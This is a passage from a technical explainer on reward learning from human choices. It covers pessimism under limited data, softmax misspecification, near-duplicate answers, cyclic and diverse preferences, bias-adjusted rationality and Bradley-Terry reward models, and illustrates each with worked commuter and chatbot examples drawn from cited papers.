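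When n is large, the expected loss is therefore about 0.27, and collecting more comparisons of the two toll roads will not reduce it. Zhu and colleagues give a more cautious lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1, but their written proof covers only n above 500. As n grows, the average error over the compared pairs shrinks towards zero, so the reward model looks increasingly accurate on the kind of data used to train it.

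### Pessimism

To remedy this, Zhu and colleagues propose distrusting options that the data do not cover. Their method considers every set of weights within the error bound, finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of them, and picks the policy for which that value is highest. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the method measures rewards relative to a reference option, which here could be the free road without a view.

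The weight on tolls could be almost anything, so the toll roads have a poor worst case. The weight on views is known precisely once n is large, and the method chooses the free road with a view. With fewer answers it may choose the free road without one, which lowers the reward by only 0.1. The estimated value of a view is two standard errors above zero after about 1,600 comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues proved that the loss from this method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in the example. In simulations of it with 10 to 500 comparisons, the method's loss fell as n grew, while the ordinary method kept choosing badly. More generally, the loss is at most the error bound multiplied by a factor that measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the comparisons contain no information about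 what makes the best policy good, pessimism gives no useful guarantee either.

Computing the worst case over all plausible weights is impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in language-model training as a substitute. It is imperfect because a kind of answer can be common under the reference policy but rare among the comparisons. They also link their example to *over-optimisation*, which Gao and colleagues observed in 2022. As training against a learned reward continues, the true reward first rises and then falls. The guarantees assume fixed features and a linear reward. For non-linear rewards, the error bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data.

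### With a limited number of demonstrations

For maximum-entropy IRL, Zhu and colleagues' bound has the same √(d/n) form, multiplied by the number of possible trajectories. That number is about a million in a commuter's network with twenty stages. Taken literally, the bound would require about a trillion times as many demonstrations to offset this factor.

Demonstrations are much more informative than the factor of a million suggests. In the twenty-stage network, each trip records twenty choices between a main road and a back street, so one trip gives as much information about the difference between the two as twenty comparisons of trips that differ at a single stage. The factor comes from the method of proof, and Zhu and colleagues expect that splitting demonstrations into pairs, as described earlier, could reduce it.

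The 2025 paper *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* avoids counting trajectories by estimating the policy first. It fits the action probabilities by maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity, then calculates a reward from their logarithms. It bounds the error for a finite number of observations, accounting for the dependence between one person's successive choices. It also gives a method for unknown transition probabilities, with separate bounds for the errors from estimating the policy, approximating the transitions and running the algorithm.

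The log-probability of an action is hard to estimate when the action is rare. Suppose we see a driver pass through a junction 1,000 times. If the driver takes a road half the time, the estimated log-probability of that choice has a standard error of about 0.03. If the driver takes it 1% of the time, we have only about ten observations of it, and the standard error is about 0.3. The estimated rewards are therefore least certain for actions that people avoid, and a planner may need those rewards to know how bad a mistake would be.

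Even perfect estimates of the action probabilities leave the reward undetermined by one free number for each state, the ambiguity Cao and colleagues described. The 2025 analysis chooses these numbers by least squares, which selects a single reward from all those that fit. This gives the statistical estimation a well-defined target, but the paper states explicitly that it only picks a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. If the junction is rebuilt, the selected reward may predict the driver's next turn no better than log π did.

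## What happens when people do not choose by softmax?

The limits in the last section apply even if people choose exactly by softmax. If they don't, the fitted reward can also be wrong in ways that more data won't correct. Some departures from softmax do little harm, but others reverse the fitted reward's ranking of the options.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive to work or take a blue bus. The bus company then paints half its buses red, and the commuter doesn't care about the colour. We would expect them to go on driving half the time and to take each kind of bus a quarter of the time. But the softmax gives three equally good options a probability of one third each, so the predicted probability of driving falls from 50% to 33%. With ten colours of bus, it would fall to 9%.

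The bus example is the usual form of the near-duplicate objection that Debreu raised against Luce's choice axiom in 1960. The softmax treats the commuter's impressions of the two buses as independent, but anything that makes the blue bus attractive on a particular morning, such as rain, makes the red one attractive too.

IRL can make the same mistake in reverse. If an observer sees the commuter drive 50% of the time and take each bus 25% of the time, a softmax fit will give driving a reward that is log 2, or about 0.69, higher than that of either bus. If the company then paints every bus blue again, the observer will expect the commuter to drive 67% of the time, but the commuter will still drive 50% of the time.

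Economists handle the buses by grouping similar options, so that the commuter first chooses between car and bus and then between colours. The movements of a robot arm don't fall into such neat groups, because they vary continuously. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, therefore divided each trajectory's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′), where the sum runs over all trajectories τ′, including τ itself.

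The similarity s is 1 for two trajectories with the same features and falls towards 0 as their features diverge. The similarities sum to 2 for each bus and 1 for the car, so the probabilities are 25% for each bus and 50% for the car.

They tested the idea on 77 people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of people went left. A separate group of 37 people saw two extra paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The softmax predicts that 23% of this group would go left, and the corrected model predicts 47.5% if it counts the three right-hand paths as one. In fact 41% went left, which is significantly different from the softmax prediction but not from the corrected one. A partial correction would also fit, since setting the similarity between the right-hand paths to 0.65 gives exactly 41%.

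The correction also changes how much a robot learns from a demonstration. Under the softmax, a demonstration with many close neighbours influences the inferred reward much less than one with few. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to show a robot arm how to carry a coffee mug, then inferred rewards using different random samples of alternative trajectories. When they used one demonstration at a time, the correction made the results more consistent across samples on two of the three tasks. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, it made the results less consistent.

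### Circular preferences

A pairwise comparison has only two options, so duplicates can't be added to it. But comparisons can reveal preferences that no reward function can represent. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A.

Softmax choosers would produce circles equally often in both directions. Here, if we ask about each pair once, the probability of a circle is 8/27 in one direction and only 1/27 in the other.

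This can happen even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of this kind and show what happens when we fit a Bradley-Terry reward anyway. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward r satisfies

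Σ q(z) × P(y beats z) = Σ q(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) for every answer y,

where q(z) is the probability of drawing answer z for a comparison. Each answer's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate, but only on average over its opponents. The fitted reward therefore depends on which opponents are common.

| How often each answer is drawn | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
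| Equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B and C a quarter each | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| B half the time, A and C a quarter each | 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |
| C half the time, A and B a quarter each | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The judges are the same in every row, but the highest reward always goes to the answer that usually beats the most common one. If developers train a model towards that answer and collect new comparisons from the trained model, a different answer will get the highest reward. Munos and colleagues proved that whenever the best Bradley-Terry reward fails to fit people's preferences exactly, drawing the same answers in different proportions gives a different reward.

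They instead train a model that takes both answers as input and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is the *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the judge's preferred answer wins. In the example, it gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always answered A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always answered C.

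The equilibrium also responds more smoothly to changes in the population. In another of their examples, three groups of almost equal size have preferences that form a cycle. The fitted reward is highest for one answer when the first group makes up 33% of people, and for another when it makes up 34%. A policy that maximises reward therefore switches completely from one answer to the other, while the equilibrium probabilities shift by about a percentage point.

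In an experiment on summarising text, the language model PaLM 2 picked summaries from the best version of this method over those from ordinary RLHF 60% of the time. The researchers caution that the two methods rely on different learned models and that the comparison doesn't show which is better. They also note a long dispute about whether individuals have circular preferences. Someone who asks a question receives only one answer, so a policy that is fair to three groups on average can still give most people an answer they don't prefer.

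### Judges who disagree

A population of softmax choosers generally doesn't behave like a single softmax chooser, even if everyone wants the same thing. Suppose A is better than B by 3 and B is better than C by 3. Half the judges follow the softmax with β = 1, and the other half answer at random (β = 0). Together they prefer A to B with odds of 2.7 to 1, and B to C with the same odds. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds and predicts 7 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 3 to 1.

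When judges want different things, the fitted reward combines their preferences by ranking answers by average win rate, because the right-hand side of the equation for win rates rises with r(y). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) pointed out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this is the *Borda count*, an 18th-century voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer its own score.

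Suppose 70% of judges rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. The table shows each answer's average win rate against the others and the fitted reward when we compare every pair equally often. The last two columns show the results after we add a near-copy of C.

| Answer | Win rate | Fitted reward | Win rate with the copy | Fitted reward with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
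| A | 70% | 1.82 | 70% | 1.61 |
| B | 65% | 1.66 | 77% | 1.87 |
| C | 15% | 0 | 27% | 0 |

The copy moves B ahead of A, although 70% of judges still prefer A to B. B benefits because it always beats C, and there are now two versions of C. Duplicates therefore cause problems for comparisons too, because they change which pairs are compared. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) expect such near-copies to be common in language-model data, because a model often words the same answer in several ways. They also warn that training can magnify small differences in reward. With λ = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of A over B by 4.9 without the copy, and divide them by 14 with it.

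It isn't obvious that A should win. B is nobody's last choice, and the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over strong but narrow support. Critics object that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. But whether we favour A or B, it is hard to justify a result that depends on how many versions of C we include.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fitting method is sensitive to near-copies and proposed a fix. They weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The two versions of C then split the weight that C had alone, and A returns to the top. In a test with descriptions of Paris and simulated judges, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method. Under the weighted method, the rewards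 barely changed. Procaccia and colleagues say they don't know how common the problem is in practice.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and fit the reward to the results. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks answers by the number of pairwise majority votes they win. Answer A then comes first with or without the copy. But the labels no longer show whether 51% or 99% of judges agreed.

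Ranking answers by their win rates also gives judges a reason to lie. With the copy in the data, the 70% who like A best could put it back on top by claiming to prefer C to B.

### How much people care

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose leaving this information out makes an answer better by 0.1 for 80% of users and worse by 10 for the other 20%. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the fitted reward is higher without the information by log 4, or 1.39, even though the average of the users' own rewards is higher with it by 1.92.

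The fitted reward would be more accurate here if users sometimes made mistakes. If each user followed the softmax, the high-income students would be almost evenly split, and only 42% of all answers would favour leaving the information out. The fitted reward would then correctly favour including it, but only by 0.32. This is still far too small, because someone with a very strong preference can do no more than give the same answer every time.

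No other way of fitting the reward can fix this in general. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with two judges and two answers, even unlimited softmax comparisons can't determine the judges' average reward if we don't know which judge made each comparison. Suppose the first answer wins 70% of the comparisons. Both judges might find it better by 0.85, or one might find it better by 10 and the other worse by 0.4, for an average of 4.8.

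One response is *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on a mixture of data in which some judges had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones. The model detected the conflict even though the data did not label it. When the researchers penalised answers whose scores were uncertain, the model was much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

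*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one answer is preferred to another is the chance that its rating is higher when both ratings are drawn at random. If judges are divided, an answer's rating distribution can have two peaks. Such a model can also represent preferences that form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, answer A is equally likely to be rated 2, 4 or 9, B to be rated 1, 6 or 8, and C to be rated 3, 5 or 7. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But all three have an average rating of 5, so training a policy on the average treats them as equally good.

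### Careless and biased answers

Using a single β means assuming that every choice is equally reliable, but driving a robot through a slippery course is much harder than saying which of two courses looks better. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated a separate β for each kind of feedback. They first asked people to pursue rewards that the researchers already knew, because it's impossible to separate β from the scale of the reward using choices alone.

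Research has found that assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming one too low. Suppose we think that either the main road or the back street is better by 1, with equal probability. A driver with β = 0.5 takes the back street once. We should now be 62% sure that the back street is better. If we assume β = 5, we'll be 99% sure, even though the driver may have made a mistake. If we assume β = 0.1, we'll be 52% sure, which is too cautious but easier to correct with more data.

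In simulations, fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, such as paying too little attention to later rewards. It didn't help when the simulated person was too optimistic about chance events, because no single β described that behaviour well. In a study of seven people, fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations on a difficult interface. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

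The best kind of feedback also depended on β, with demonstrations giving more information when people were very reliable and comparisons giving more otherwise. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations are most useful at the start, but they simulated a person who never made mistakes, so the finding may not hold for careless people.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, went further and set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that a known cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The comparison then gets

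β = σ(k × (θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. (This θ isn't a reward weight.)

The researchers built comparisons from about 29,000 questions that cover 29 biases. Each comparison paired a correct answer with a biased one, and in the main test the labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

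| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, a three-to-one majority of biased labels produced a model that was almost always wrong, because training favours whichever answer has the higher reward. Reversing the order of the two rewards requires a β more than three times as high for the correct labels as for the biased ones. Setting β this way needs a good bias detector. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the biases that the detector recognised at least 85% of the time, and by at most one point for those where it did little better than guessing.

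These labels were simulated, and the researchers chose k and θ using known correct answers, which most real preference data lack. A β between 0 and 1 can also only discount a biased answer, not treat it as evidence for the opposite preference, even when we know the direction of the bias. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the method uses a language model to decide which human preferences to take seriously.

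Reliability can also change as people learn. A commuter who has just moved to a city will try several routes before settling on one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer during this period. If we know only that the commuter's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn which route is best by assuming it's the one they took last. But we can't learn how much better it is, however long we watch. If the commuter follows a softmax and their estimates of the routes converge on the truth, we can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from how often they take each route.

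### How wrong can the choice model be?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked more generally how far people's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. If we assume that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its ordinary optimal value, Q\*, then the action they take most often in each state will have the highest inferred value. As long as that action is the best one in every state, the inferred reward gives us the right policy, even if the actual choice probabilities are far from a softmax.

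The trajectory model is less robust. In the network with a fork after the left turn, suppose again that both left-hand routes are better than the right-hand one by 0.3. A driver who follows the step-by-step rule usually turns left, which is correct, but still takes the right-hand route more often than either left-hand one. Fitting the trajectory model to these choices therefore makes the right-hand route appear better by 0.39.

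If we misjudge how much people discount the future, we can also infer the wrong order of rewards. Suppose a driver can take a parking space worth 1 now, or drive on to one worth 1.6 a step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second space is worth only 0.8 to them when they choose, so they take the first 55% of the time. If we know that the first space is worth 1 but assume a discount factor of 0.9, we'll infer that the second is worth 0.89. We would then recommend the wrong space to a driver who could reach both equally quickly. Skalse and Abate concluded in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that even mild errors in the choice model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

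In 2023, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that small, carefully chosen departures from the assumed choice model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But they also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in that model.

Both results are possible because a small error in choice probability affects the inferred difference much more when a choice is near-certain than when it is close to even. If one option is better by 8, a person who picks the worse option once in 100 choices differs from the softmax prediction by less than one percentage point, but we'll infer a difference of 4.6 instead of 8. When a choice is close to even, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred difference by only 0.04.

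### Is the right order enough?

Whether people choose by softmax may not matter much if training needs only the order of the answers, as Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Applying any increasing function to a reward doesn't change which answer is best. On this view, the Bradley-Terry model doesn't have to describe how people choose, and other methods that recover the order would do just as well.

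The argument holds when a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward. It also makes random carelessness less worrying. In the example where half the judges answered at random, if every pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards of A and B differ by 0.71, as do those of B and C. Both true differences are 3, but the fitted order is still correct.

The ranking is less reliable when judges compare few of the possible pairs. Suppose the same judges compare A directly with an answer X, which is worse by 3. They never compare B with X, but they find B better than Y by 1.45 and Y better than X by 1.45. A is therefore the best answer, by 0.1. Random choices shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones, so the fitted reward puts A above X by 0.98 and B above X by 1.28, which ranks B first. Unlimited data on the same three pairs wouldn't correct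 this, though comparing A and B directly would help. Developers rarely compare every pair of answers, so this error could realistically occur in practice.

The sizes of the rewards also matter if training includes a KL penalty, because the optimal policy then depends on the differences between rewards. In the earlier example of three summaries with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the third was the most likely when λ = 1, at 53%. If we change the second reward to 1.9, the rewards stay in the same order, but the second summary becomes the most likely, at 50%, and the third falls to 37%.

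Finally, a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may have to give a worse answer to one prompt to give a better answer to another. Munos and colleagues construct such a case with three answers whose rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69, where the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly. Suppose training can produce either a model that always gives the third answer, or one that gives the second answer a third of the time and the first answer otherwise. The second model has the higher average reward, 0.73 against 0.69, yet people prefer the other model's answer 50.5% of the time. Applying an increasing function to the rewards keeps the answers in the same order but can give either model the higher average, so the order alone doesn't determine which model to train.
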